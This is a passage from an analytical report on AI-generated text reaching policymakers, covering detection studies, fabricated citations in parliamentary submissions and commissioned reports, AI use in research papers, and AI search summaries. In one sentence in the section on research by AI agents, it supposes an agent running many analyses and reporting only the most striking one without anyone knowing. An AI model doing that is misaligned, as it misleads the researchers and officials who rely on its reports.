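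Financial analysts' reports are closer to regulatory filings, since a named professional signs them and can face consequences for errors. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) covers 32,516 such reports from 2023 and 2024. Pangram found AI text in 105 of them, or 0.3%, and rated 29 as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted. The researchers chose Pangram because it rarely flags human writing as AI, and accepted that it would miss some AI text as a result. Liang and colleagues estimated their 24% across a whole collection without classifying individual documents, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But they cover roughly the same period, and the difference in method probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

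One explanation is that people avoid models when they are personally answerable for the text. That would also fit the low FCC figures, because lawyers sign those filings. But it can't be the full explanation, because opinion writers sign their work too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) reports on 45,000 opinion pieces from the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. They were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI-generated text as news articles in the same papers, and prominent public figures had written many of the pieces the detector flagged. A wrong number in an opinion piece rarely has consequences for its author, whereas an analyst or a lawyer could lose a client over one. So the fear of consequences may matter more than the signature. If so, AI use in filings should grow as firms become more confident in the tools.

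Readers can't count on writers to disclose that they used AI. The same researchers manually checked 100 of the newspaper articles that the detector had flagged and found that only five disclosed any use of AI.

Analysts also get a lot of information from organisations' websites. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that, in August 2026, a model had written or edited text on 29.5% of .com pages, 14.6% of .org pages and 5.8% of .gov pages. They used two detectors and corrected for each one's typical errors, partly by running them on pages from before 2022, when almost any page flagged had to be a false positive.

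The Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, much lower than the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for such pages. Both teams used the free version of Pangram. Much of the difference probably comes from the correction for missed text and from how much editing a page needs before it counts. The Next Web (2026) reports that Pew's figure was around 10% for .com, 4.6% for .org and roughly 1% for .gov.

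The two teams' estimates differ by a factor of about three, but both found that .com pages are roughly twice as likely as .org pages to contain AI text, and that government pages are much less likely than either. Most think tanks, charities and trade associations have .org addresses, but so do churches and software projects, and submissions tend to be PDF files rather than web pages. I would therefore not use 14.6% as an estimate for policy documents, though that figure does suggest that organisations of this general kind use models for a noticeable part of what they publish.

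Governments have started drafting with AI too. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. In 2021 the scores were close to zero for all ten sources, but by 2026 four showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. In the United States the strongest signs were in an army journal (about 10% of the text) and in news from the military research agency DARPA (8%). The researchers found none in documents about AI in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, or in releases from the White House science office. The Federal Register result rests on 86 documents from 2026, which is reasonable evidence, but the White House result rests on only five.

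The Chinese pattern was nearly the opposite. The internet regulator, which writes many of China's rules on generative AI, had one of the highest Chinese scores, at 13%. An analyst in London or Washington who reads foreign AI rules for comparison may therefore already be reading some model-written text. But Pangram hasn't been independently tested much on Chinese, and the company helped fund the study.

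For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older British and Swedish parliamentary texts and on model-written versions of the same texts. When they applied it to recent material, they found a steady rise in undisclosed AI use in both parliaments from 2022 onwards. Some of that rise might come from politicians picking up phrases common in chatbot output, but probably not most of it.

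### The Guardian's search of Australian submissions

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that doesn't exist, or that doesn't say what the citing text claims. Language models produce them because references are easy to imitate. References have a fixed format, and models are trained on thousands of real ones, so a model can combine the name of a researcher who works on the subject with a likely title and a suitable journal, whether or not the paper exists. The more thoroughly the training data covers a field, the more convincing the fabricated references are.

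In 2026 Guardian Australia looked for such references in submissions to parliamentary inquiries. According to the Italian news agency AGI and the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, Guardian Australia's reporters used a computer program to extract the references from all submissions to the current parliament and compare them with several academic databases. They then manually checked the submissions in which a high share of the references had no match.

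The manual check was necessary because databases leave out many real works, such as old books and government reports, and a misspelt title can prevent a match. But no reporter would have looked at a submission with one invented study among forty real ones, because its share of unmatched references would have been low. Submissions without references could not show up either.

The reporters found at least 39 submissions with apparently invented references. Some had a few bad citations, and in others none of the cited works existed. The people and organisations responsible came from across the political spectrum. Many told the newspaper that they hadn't known AI could make this kind of mistake, or that they had known but missed the errors. Their accounts suggest carelessness more than an attempt to mislead parliament, but an official who relies on an invented study is misled either way.

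Some of the material reached committee reports. This is the most worrying part, because a committee report carries parliament's authority and later analysts will cite it without checking the submission. Search engines now sometimes describe the invented works as real, so a quick check is less reliable than it used to be.

A submission to an inquiry on domestic violence and suicide cited a work under the name of Divna Haslam, a clinical psychologist at the University of Queensland. She had not written it, and it misrepresented her team's findings. Haslam said it looked real enough to convince anyone who only glanced at it. Drilldown Reports, which made the submission, told the Guardian that it had used AI in its research and had later spotted the errors, but that the deadline for corrections had passed. Its spokesperson blamed human error, saying someone had failed to upload the right document.

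The chair of the inquiry committee said that committees should accept evidence for what it is and then test it through the inquiry. That works for witnesses the committee questions in person. But most people who send in a submission never appear at a hearing, so staff would have to look up their references.

The reporters also found more than 100 submissions with links carrying a tag that ChatGPT automatically adds to the links it provides. AGI rightly treats this as another sign of how widely people use language models. Unlike the invented references, though, a tagged link usually leads to a real page. The tag shows that a chatbot picked the source, but it doesn't show who wrote the prose. The count also misses anyone who deleted the tag, retyped the reference in a formal style, or used a chatbot that adds no tag. The real number is probably several times higher, though nobody can say how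 many times.

Australian committees had an earlier warning in 2023, when a group of accounting academics apologised for false allegations against Deloitte and KPMG in their submission to a Senate inquiry into consulting firms. Google's Bard chatbot had made up the allegations. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* quotes Richard Pye, the Clerk of the Senate, as saying that staff did not routinely use tools to spot AI-written passages. He hoped that a trial of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, might lead to a way of flagging them. He also warned against dismissing AI-assisted submissions automatically, because the tools help people who would otherwise struggle to contribute.

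*Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026) describes a Senate inquiry into misinformation about climate and energy that received 247 written submissions. Some contained fake content that people had generated with AI.

Politicians can also submit AI-written material themselves. Frank Pangallo, then a Liberal candidate in South Australia, gave a parliamentary committee a list of papers supposedly linking desalination plants to harmful algal blooms, but the papers did not exist. According to the Premier of South Australia's *libs dodgy document scandal deepens*, Pangallo first blamed an administrative error, then a member of staff, and finally admitted using an AI application. The premier's office was campaigning against him, so its tone needs discounting, but he had told the committee he was relying on facts he had "actually researched".

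### Reports that governments pay for

Invented references have also appeared in reports that departments commissioned themselves. Officials trust these reports more than lobbyists' submissions, whose footnotes they might reasonably doubt.

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that one citation credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book she had never written. He found around 20 errors, which the Australian Financial Review reported in August. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In October the department posted a corrected version disclosing that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model, and Deloitte repaid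 the last instalment of its fee.

Deloitte and the department both said that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. This could be true, since much of the review dealt with how the system worked and didn't depend on academic literature. But it is an odd defence, because it implies that the removed references never supported the conclusions, and readers had no way to tell which footnotes did. Rudge objected that nobody could trust the recommendations of a report built in this way.

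In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew his department's draft national AI policy after the news site News24 found that it cited academic references that didn't exist. He said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The draft was already out for public comment, so people may already have been preparing responses to a document that relied on some sources that didn't exist.

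Rudge found the Deloitte errors, and journalists found the ones in South Africa and in the 39 submissions. All were outsiders who found the errors after publication. We can't work out from reported cases how often officials catch such errors, because the ones that staff catch quietly don't make the news. The reported cases do show that a report with an invented book in its footnotes can pass through a large consultancy and a government department. Rudge had an advantage that few officials would have, because he knew the supposed author and her work.

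### Why checking references is not enough

Staff can check whether a cited paper exists, which takes a few minutes with a library catalogue, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it, which takes longer because someone has to read the relevant part. An agency with 60 filings of 30 references each would have 1,800 references to check, which one person could do in a few weeks.

Neither check catches one-sided framing. Suppose there are 20 decent studies of some safety requirement, and 12 find that the benefits exceed the costs while 8 find the reverse. A submission cites six studies, all from the 8. Every reference is real and every summary is accurate, so the submission passes both checks. If the six had been picked at random, the chance of all of them coming from the 8 would be less than one in a thousand. But only an analyst who already knows about the other 14 studies can see that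 anything is wrong. Any other analyst would have to do the literature review that the submission appears to provide.

Lobbyists were choosing studies that suited their case long before chatbots existed, and officials know it. But lobbyists who use chatbots may know less about the evidence they leave out. A lobbyist who reads 20 studies and cites six can discuss the other 14 if an official asks. One who asks a chatbot for evidence that a requirement costs too much may only ever see the six, and so leaves out the others unintentionally and can't discuss them.

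Invented references will probably become rarer, because chatbots that search the web before answering can cite pages they have retrieved. The tagged links in the Australian submissions show that people already use chatbots this way. Fewer made-up studies would be an improvement, but it would also remove the clue that led the Guardian to those 39 submissions, even if the same people still let a chatbot choose their evidence. Fabricated references could disappear even as AI had more influence on what officials read.

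Regulators have traditionally relied on opposing sides to supply the evidence that the other leaves out. If a manufacturer omits the 12 favourable studies, a consumer group will send them in. This works fairly well when both sides have money and do their own research, but less well when only one side has the staff to file a long submission. It could fail if both sides ask similar models for their evidence and the models tend to omit the same studies.

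## Research papers written or produced with AI

Even if lobbyists on every side let chatbots choose their studies, an agency could still get sound evidence as long as people had done the research carefully. But researchers use AI too, and some don't check its output.

Suppose a researcher finishes a paper in March on what it costs to test AI models for dangerous abilities. She immediately posts it as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. She might use arXiv, the main archive for computer science, mathematics and physics, or SSRN, which covers social science and law. In June a trade association cites the paper in a comment, and in December agency staff put its cost figure into their own analysis. Her journal may still be looking for reviewers, so possibly nobody outside the research team has checked the figure.

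Before the trade association sees the paper, a model can search the earlier literature, suggest the study's design, write the analysis code and draft the text. A journal's reviewer may also use a model to help with the review. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) cites work by Latona and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted reviews were widespread and raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. So even a peer-reviewed paper may have had less human scrutiny than an analyst would assume.

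### What commenters cite when the rule is about AI

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the middle step of this path, the citation of sources in public comments. They gathered 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI. Many of these dockets have not led to a regulation, and some only requested information. The researchers kept 2,664 substantive comments, mainly by dropping near-identical campaign letters and anything under two pages, then extracted the citations and sorted them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

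Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation. Comments of equal length from universities, civil society groups and government bodies had more than twice as many citations, and those from trade associations had 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. This is some evidence against the worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical papers, at least through public comments.

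Preprints made up 41.9% of the research citations (1,867 of 4,451). The share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups, but the differences weren't significant once the researchers accounted for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. More will probably do so, because many of the others were recent.

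Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55%. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

When businesses cited their own research papers, 64.1% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business percentage is less serious than it sounds because it represents only 75 of 117 citations, while universities cited their own preprints 178 times. According to the paper's discussion, businesses most often refer to their own research, but its table shows that universities' own work makes up 40% of the research they cite, compared with 16% for businesses.

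The title comes from Roger Pielke's distinction between "honest brokers", experts who widen a policymaker's options, and "issue advocates", who narrow them. Tran and colleagues class civil society groups as honest brokers because the groups cite many sources of every kind. That seems generous, because a comment can cite forty sources of four kinds that all favour the same option. Tran and colleagues did not record which options commenters supported or what they used each citation for.

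The study also did not measure whether a model wrote any of the cited papers or the comments. It shows that about two in five research citations in AI dockets go to work that had not passed peer review at the time, but the number that lead to AI-written or AI-influenced work is unknown.

It also did not track whether the citations carried over into agencies' decisions. Tran and colleagues mention two studies that bear on this. Suh and Byrne found that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024, so preprints clearly get past the comment stage. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a comment, along with the preprint behind it, only to show a court that it has read them.

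### Estimating AI writing from word counts

The main estimates of AI writing in science come from measuring how much more often words that models overuse now appear across a whole literature, not from classifying single papers.

Let *q* be the share of abstracts that contain a given word. Let *h* be the share that would contain it if people wrote everything themselves, *m* the share among abstracts that a model helped to write, and *β* the proportion of abstracts with such help. Then

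*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βm*, so *β* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate *h* by fitting a straight line to data from 2018–2022 and extending it. They can't observe *m*, but it is at most 1, so *β* is at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts (*q*), compared with 33% on the extended line (*h*). A model had therefore helped with at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of the abstracts.

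The single word "these" gives a weak bound because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it. The researchers therefore counted the texts that contain at least one word from a long list. If the list is long enough, nearly every AI-assisted text contains one of its words, which brings *m* close to 1 and the bound close to the true value. But if the list is too long, nearly every human text contains one too, and the estimate becomes unstable. They chose the list that gave the highest bound with an acceptable error. In simulations where they knew the right answer, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

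The same group's earlier paper, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), gave lower bounds ranging from under 5% to over 30% across fields, countries and journals. It used the simple gap *q* − *h*, which is well below the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the 2024 share at 31% for abstracts and 52% for whole papers, while studies using the simple gap had reported 12% to 16%.

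Liang and colleagues, who also produced the estimates for consumer complaints and press releases, measure *m* directly by counting words in model-produced text. They published their study of science in *Nature Human Behaviour* in December 2025. A matching chapter in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) covers 1,121,912 papers up to September 2024. AI use grew fastest in computer science and was lower in mathematics and in the Nature Portfolio journals. For early 2024, the team had estimated 17% for computer science preprints and 7% for Nature Portfolio papers. Estimates made this way depend on which model produced the sample text and what the researchers asked it to do. Another team that used the method on computer science abstracts from the same period estimated 35%.

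Newer studies cover single fields. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) and *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) both use word-frequency methods. Elazar and Antoniak applied Liang's method to arXiv abstracts.

| Papers | Period | Estimated share with AI help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
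| Biomedicine, whole papers | December 2025 | 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedicine, abstracts | December 2025 | 68% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Astronomy | First half of 2026 | 87% | *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* |
| Civil engineering, abstracts | 2025 | 27% | *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* |
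| Computer science reviews, abstracts | 2025 | 28% | Elazar and Antoniak |
| Other computer science, abstracts | 2025 | 19% | Elazar and Antoniak |

The estimates for different fields aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that astronomers use AI four times as much as computer scientists. The biomedical 89% counts a paper if a model left traces anywhere in it, while Liang's method is closer to measuring the share of text that a model wrote or changed. Use is also rising so fast that a few months make a big difference. The astronomy estimate was 20% for 2024 and 54% for 2025, and the 2025 figure could be up to 26 points too low, according to the same study.

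All these methods assume that human vocabulary would otherwise have followed its earlier trend. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it, which would raise the estimates. Others avoid the telltale words, which would lower the estimates. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that researchers noticed words such as "delve" in the spring of 2024 and quickly removed them from their abstracts. Neither effect seems large enough to explain most of the rise. The biomedical figures also roughly agree with a Wiley survey from mid-2025, in which over 70% of researchers said they used models for help with writing.

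### Language editing

Much of this use is probably researchers tidying up their English. An estimated 72% of biomedical papers from 2025 had AI help when the first author worked in a country without a native English-speaking majority, compared with 37% of other papers. The estimates were 85% for South Korea and 28% for the UK. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length from December 2025 and found traces of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections, where much of the wording is routine.

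*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 for signs that language models were changing what scientists study. Usage trends changed after 2022 for about 1,070 of the 14,484 words tested, most in computer science and least in mathematics. But the range of topics, the structure of papers and the density of technical terms mostly stayed on their earlier trends. Although biomedical papers seemed to be converging on fewer topics, this pattern disappeared when standard publishing boilerplate was removed from the comparison.

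This is reasonable evidence that most AI-assisted papers are still ordinary papers. It is weaker evidence that AI editing never changes a claim, since none of these measures would detect a change from "was associated with" to "reduces". An official in a hurry reads the abstract and the discussion, where AI use is also highest.

### Invented citations and fabricated papers

The best evidence that AI has damaged the research literature comes from references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Their software looked up each title in large academic databases, set aside items such as news articles, and searched Google Scholar for any still unmatched. Because some real references always fail such a search, they used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess.

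| Archive | Mainly covers | Invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| arXiv | Computer science, mathematics, physics | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine, mostly peer-reviewed | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |

If these rates held until December, the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. SSRN, where legal and policy scholars post their drafts, had the highest rate, with about one reference in 52 invented. The rise seems to have continued into 2026. According to The Next Web, a separate count found a fabricated reference in one of every 458 papers in 2025 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

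Few of the papers were entirely fake. Most of the growth came from papers with one or two invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors copied a chatbot's list without checking it. Editors rarely caught the invented references. When the researchers traced 2,241 biology preprints to their published journal versions, 85% of the invented references were still there.

In papers with invented references, the real references may matter more to an analyst than the invented ones. They leaned more towards already prominent researchers than the references in similar papers did. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it fits the worry about lobbyists who get their reading lists from chatbots. An analyst who follows up the footnotes of such a paper will find real, well-known studies but may miss good work by less famous people.

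Fabricated or template-based papers are harder to count because no catalogue lists them as fake, but invented references may hint at them. On SSRN, 51% of the senior authors who cited invented works had published nothing before 2023. These authors' output roughly tripled by 2025 relative to that of similar researchers. Some are surely honest newcomers who work faster with AI, but mass-producing papers would create the same pattern.

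Pangram's results also suggest that heavily AI-written papers are fairly common. Elazar and Antoniak ran the detector on the full texts of 430 computer science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged 58% of the full texts too. The other 42% may contain little AI-written text beyond the abstract.

### Research by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as reading papers, writing code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. In 2025 Yamada and colleagues described an agent system, The AI Scientist-v2, that had written a paper whose review scores were high enough for a conference workshop. Elazar and Antoniak treat this as preliminary evidence, which is fair because workshops accept weaker papers than the main conferences, the system's developers reported the result themselves, and reviewers normally judge a manuscript without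 repeating its experiments. The result is old for this field, so today's agents can probably do better.

Agents may first reach regulators through human-directed studies in which a model does some of the research. In one such study, by Tran and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 handled sources cited by commenters that simple rules could not classify. It searched the web, identified each source and put it in a category. The researchers kept the high-confidence answers, which covered 1,355 of the 2,714 citations, and classified the rest by hand. They then checked 623 of the high-confidence answers and found 620 correct. The model also assigned organisations to detailed industry codes, a harder task, and was right for 84% of a test sample. The researchers again kept only high-confidence answers, but any remaining errors would blur the comparison between businesses and universities.

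An analyst can judge this study because it reports what the model did and how often it was wrong. If an AI agent had run the whole study and the listed author had only read the result, the agent could have tried twenty analyses and written up only the most striking one without anyone knowing. Human researchers also do this, but they usually take longer to run that many analyses.

AI may change rulemaking most by making studies faster to produce. Agencies often give the public 30 to 60 days to comment, which is too short for most new studies, so lobbyists have had to rely on existing research. With a capable AI agent, a company could order a study after reading the proposal and attach it to its comment. If the first result was unhelpful, the company could order another, and the agency would see only the one the company submitted.

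### arXiv's restriction and what followed

On 31 October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for a view, often about policy. arXiv explained that generative AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", as quoted in a notice from HKUST Library. According to The Decoder, arXiv formally changed its moderation practice rather than its rules, and may extend the change to other fields.

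Elazar and Antoniak tested the reasoning and found it partly right. Pangram flagged 43% of the abstracts of computer science reviews posted in 2025 as AI-generated, compared with 23% for other papers. But arXiv receives far more of the other papers, so the researchers estimated about 26,800 AI-generated papers among those and only 4,800 among the reviews. If moderators restricted reviews to reduce their workload, they chose the group with fewer AI-generated papers.

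The restriction also affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category, where much of the work on AI policy appears, compared with 2% in computer vision.

Since then arXiv has added rules for individual authors. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since 21 January first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for anyone whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. 404 Media quotes examples of such evidence from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, including invented references and leftover chatbot remarks about filling in the real numbers. In July CERN Courier (2026) still described the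 ban as a clarification of existing policy.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Their doubt is reasonable, since Zhao and colleagues estimated that 79% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators before the ban. The ban will catch careless authors, but others can let a model write the whole paper and delete the chatbot's remarks before submitting it.

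Authors can also post elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository has told the university's researchers that it will take the papers arXiv now refuses. Others will presumably use SSRN, where invented references are about five times as common as on arXiv. A position paper on AI regulation may therefore still reach an agency after arXiv refuses it.

### Is AI-policy research more exposed?

Researchers on AI policy seem to use AI more than other computer science researchers. Elazar and Antoniak compared ten computer science categories and found the highest rate of AI-generated abstracts in Computers and Society, at 20%, followed by cryptography and security at 14%. The high share of reviews in Computers and Society probably explains some of the gap. When they sorted papers by topic instead, the rate was 16% for safety research but only 11% for sociology and political science, not much above several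 engineering topics.

The social scientists and lawyers who write about AI may be slower to adopt it. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked twelve words associated with LLM writing up to 2024 and found that their use grew much faster in science and engineering than in social science and the humanities. The high rate of invented references on SSRN is more recent evidence against slower adoption. It may mean that social scientists use models less for polishing prose and more for finding sources, which is riskier.

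Some AI-governance researchers disclose how they used AI models. Atkinson and O'Bryan, who looked for AI writing in government documents, say they drafted their paper with help from models, and Tran and colleagues used Claude to edit theirs.

AI developers also produce some of this research, and companies put their own papers into dockets. Their own preprints made up only about 10% of the research that businesses cited. The true share of developer research is higher, because universities and charities also cite papers from AI companies, and the study did not count those.

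Papers on AI policy are probably no more likely to be written with AI help than papers in biomedicine, where nearly nine in ten show signs of it. But the companies that an AI rule would bind supply AI tools to researchers as well as to commenters, so even an independent reply to a developer's preprint may have been written or edited with that developer's model.

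## AI search summaries in an analyst's own research

An analyst who finds a preprint in a footnote will often look it up in a search engine, and probably used the same one earlier to look for evidence. Many searches now return an AI search summary, an answer that a model writes, shown above the links. Chatbots that search the web show such an answer in place of the links. Google's search summaries, called AI Overviews, reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of their answers to medical questions.

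An AI search summary is prompted by the analyst's own question, unlike the AI material in comments, reports and papers, which is there because someone else chose to use a model. The summary appears before the analyst has read anything.

### From question to answer

Suppose an analyst types "do outside audits make AI models safer?" A typical system first rewrites this as several shorter searches, perhaps "AI audit effectiveness", "AI audit cost" and "AI audit limitations". These searches determine the scope of the answer, so if none of them mentions alternatives to audits, such as licensing or legal liability, the answer probably won't either.

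The system then retrieves matching pages from those that its crawler, the program that copies websites, could read. It cuts these pages into passages and keeps the ones that best match the question. A sentence that states a result plainly may well match better than a paragraph of caveats later in the same document.

Next, the model writes an answer from the passages that remain. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) put the typical length at 67 words, which leaves room for three or four points. Finally, the system adds links to some of the pages it used. A reader can use the links to check what is in the answer, but they don't show which passages the system dropped or which searches it never ran.

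Google says its AI summaries draw on "top web results". Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by comparing the websites cited in the summaries with those on the first page of ordinary results. They found that 29.8% of the cited sites did not appear on that page. An analyst who scrolls down to the ordinary links therefore sees a partly different set of sources, and can't easily tell why the two sets differ.

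The cited sites scored higher for credibility than the ordinary search results, although Aral and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier study that used broader categories.

### Why a chatbot ban doesn't keep summaries out

AI search summaries appear by default, without anyone having to open a chatbot. An office that blocks chatbot sites will normally still allow Google, because its staff need a search engine.

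Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an AI summary for 13.7% of them. At that rate, an analyst who ran 20 unrelated searches would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. Pew found a similar pattern in older data, with summaries on 53% of searches of ten words or more. Research questions tend to be long, so analysts probably see more summaries than most people. They may see fewer when their work is politically sensitive, since Google shows fewer summaries on such topics, though it doesn't publish its criteria.

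AI-written answers also reach analysts through legal databases. The two big commercial ones, Westlaw and LexisNexis, now offer these answers alongside their collections of judgments. Because the answers draw on real judgments, they should contain fewer invented cases, but the model still determines which cases a lawyer sees first.

Some people don't realise they are using a language model. In 2023, lawyers for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, filed invented court rulings. Cohen took the blame and said he hadn't known that the Google tool he used for legal research could make things up, according to CBS News' *Lawyer apologizes for fake quotes, fabricated judgments generated by AI*. An analyst could also break a no-AI rule unknowingly by reading the AI summary at the top of a search page.

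### What readers do with the links

In a 2025 study, Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month. The researchers then reran the participants' 68,879 unique Google searches to see which ones produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

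The gap in click rates doesn't prove that summaries make people click less. Someone who searches for an actor's age will probably get a summary, but wouldn't have read much further without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click rates, makes no causal claim for this reason.

A randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite, is better evidence than Pew's raw gap. Summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users were no more satisfied with summaries than without them. Pew's gap amounts to a 47% fall in clicks, so the summaries probably explain most of it, although the two studies covered different people.

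Among people who use chatbots for news in a given week, 42% say they often click through to original sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, puts the figure at one in four for ChatGPT users. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* concludes that almost nobody clicks through, citing a Reuters Institute survey in which only 4% of people often did. But that 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only about 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week. All these figures are self-reported and may overstate how often people click through.

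Analysts probably click through to sources more often than the general public because they have to cite them. They have less reason to do so during scoping, when they only want a rough idea of the issues and won't cite anything yet. An AI summary may then supply the list of issues without appearing in a footnote. Xu and colleagues also mention an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's support for policies, so the summaries can affect opinions as well as convey facts, at least among ordinary readers.

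### How accurate the answers are

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of four chatbots. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the chatbots the same 30 news questions, and their journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers they marked. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing links and links to pages that didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers.

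| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the average a lot. The people who marked the answers also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, and the questions included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people don't do when they search. Some of the results are still relevant to regulation. Excluding sourcing problems, 46% of answers to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" had a significant problem, compared with 18% for "Is Türkiye in the EU?" An analyst's questions are usually more like the one about tariffs.

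The journalists also judged whether each answer gave a non-expert enough context and relevant perspectives, which was the closest they came to testing framing. They found a significant problem in 14% of answers. Tilted framing is probably more common than that, because journalists can only mark down omissions they notice.

The test is now more than a year old, and the chatbots were already improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in its earlier round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures at a UN event in July 2026, so a newer round doesn't seem to have replaced them.

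More recently, Xu and colleagues tested search summaries rather than chatbots. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, or roughly one claim for every two summaries. Another 7.0% had no match in the text the researchers' software could retrieve, though some of those may have been on parts of a page that the software missed. A site's credibility was largely unrelated to whether the summary reported it correctly.

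A claim can also match its source and still be false. According to *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI errors, an AI Overview in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Checking the summary against the cited page would not have revealed the error.

### How a search can confirm an invented reference

The Guardian Australia investigation that found invented references in 39 parliamentary submissions also found a more serious version of this problem. It probably works as follows. A submission cites a study that a chatbot made up, and the committee publishes the submission on parliament's website, where search engines index it. Later, a member of the committee's staff searches Google for the study's title to check that it exists. The best match is the submission, because no real paper has that title. Google's AI summary then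 uses the submission's account to describe the study as a real paper, and links to parliament's website as the source.

According to AGI, searching for an invented reference used to make it obvious that the work didn't exist. The reporters found that Google's summaries now sometimes describe such works as genuine, and that in some cases both Google and ChatGPT cited the submission containing the false reference. Google produced such a summary for the paper falsely credited to the psychologist Divna Haslam. The reporters didn't measure how often this happens.

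The usual signs of quality make the error harder to spot. The description matches the page it cites, so it would pass the test that Xu and colleagues used. The page also belongs to a parliament, which most people would rightly consider a reputable publisher. In Pew's American data, government sites made up 6% of the links in summaries and 2% of those in ordinary results, so the summaries may favour this kind of page.

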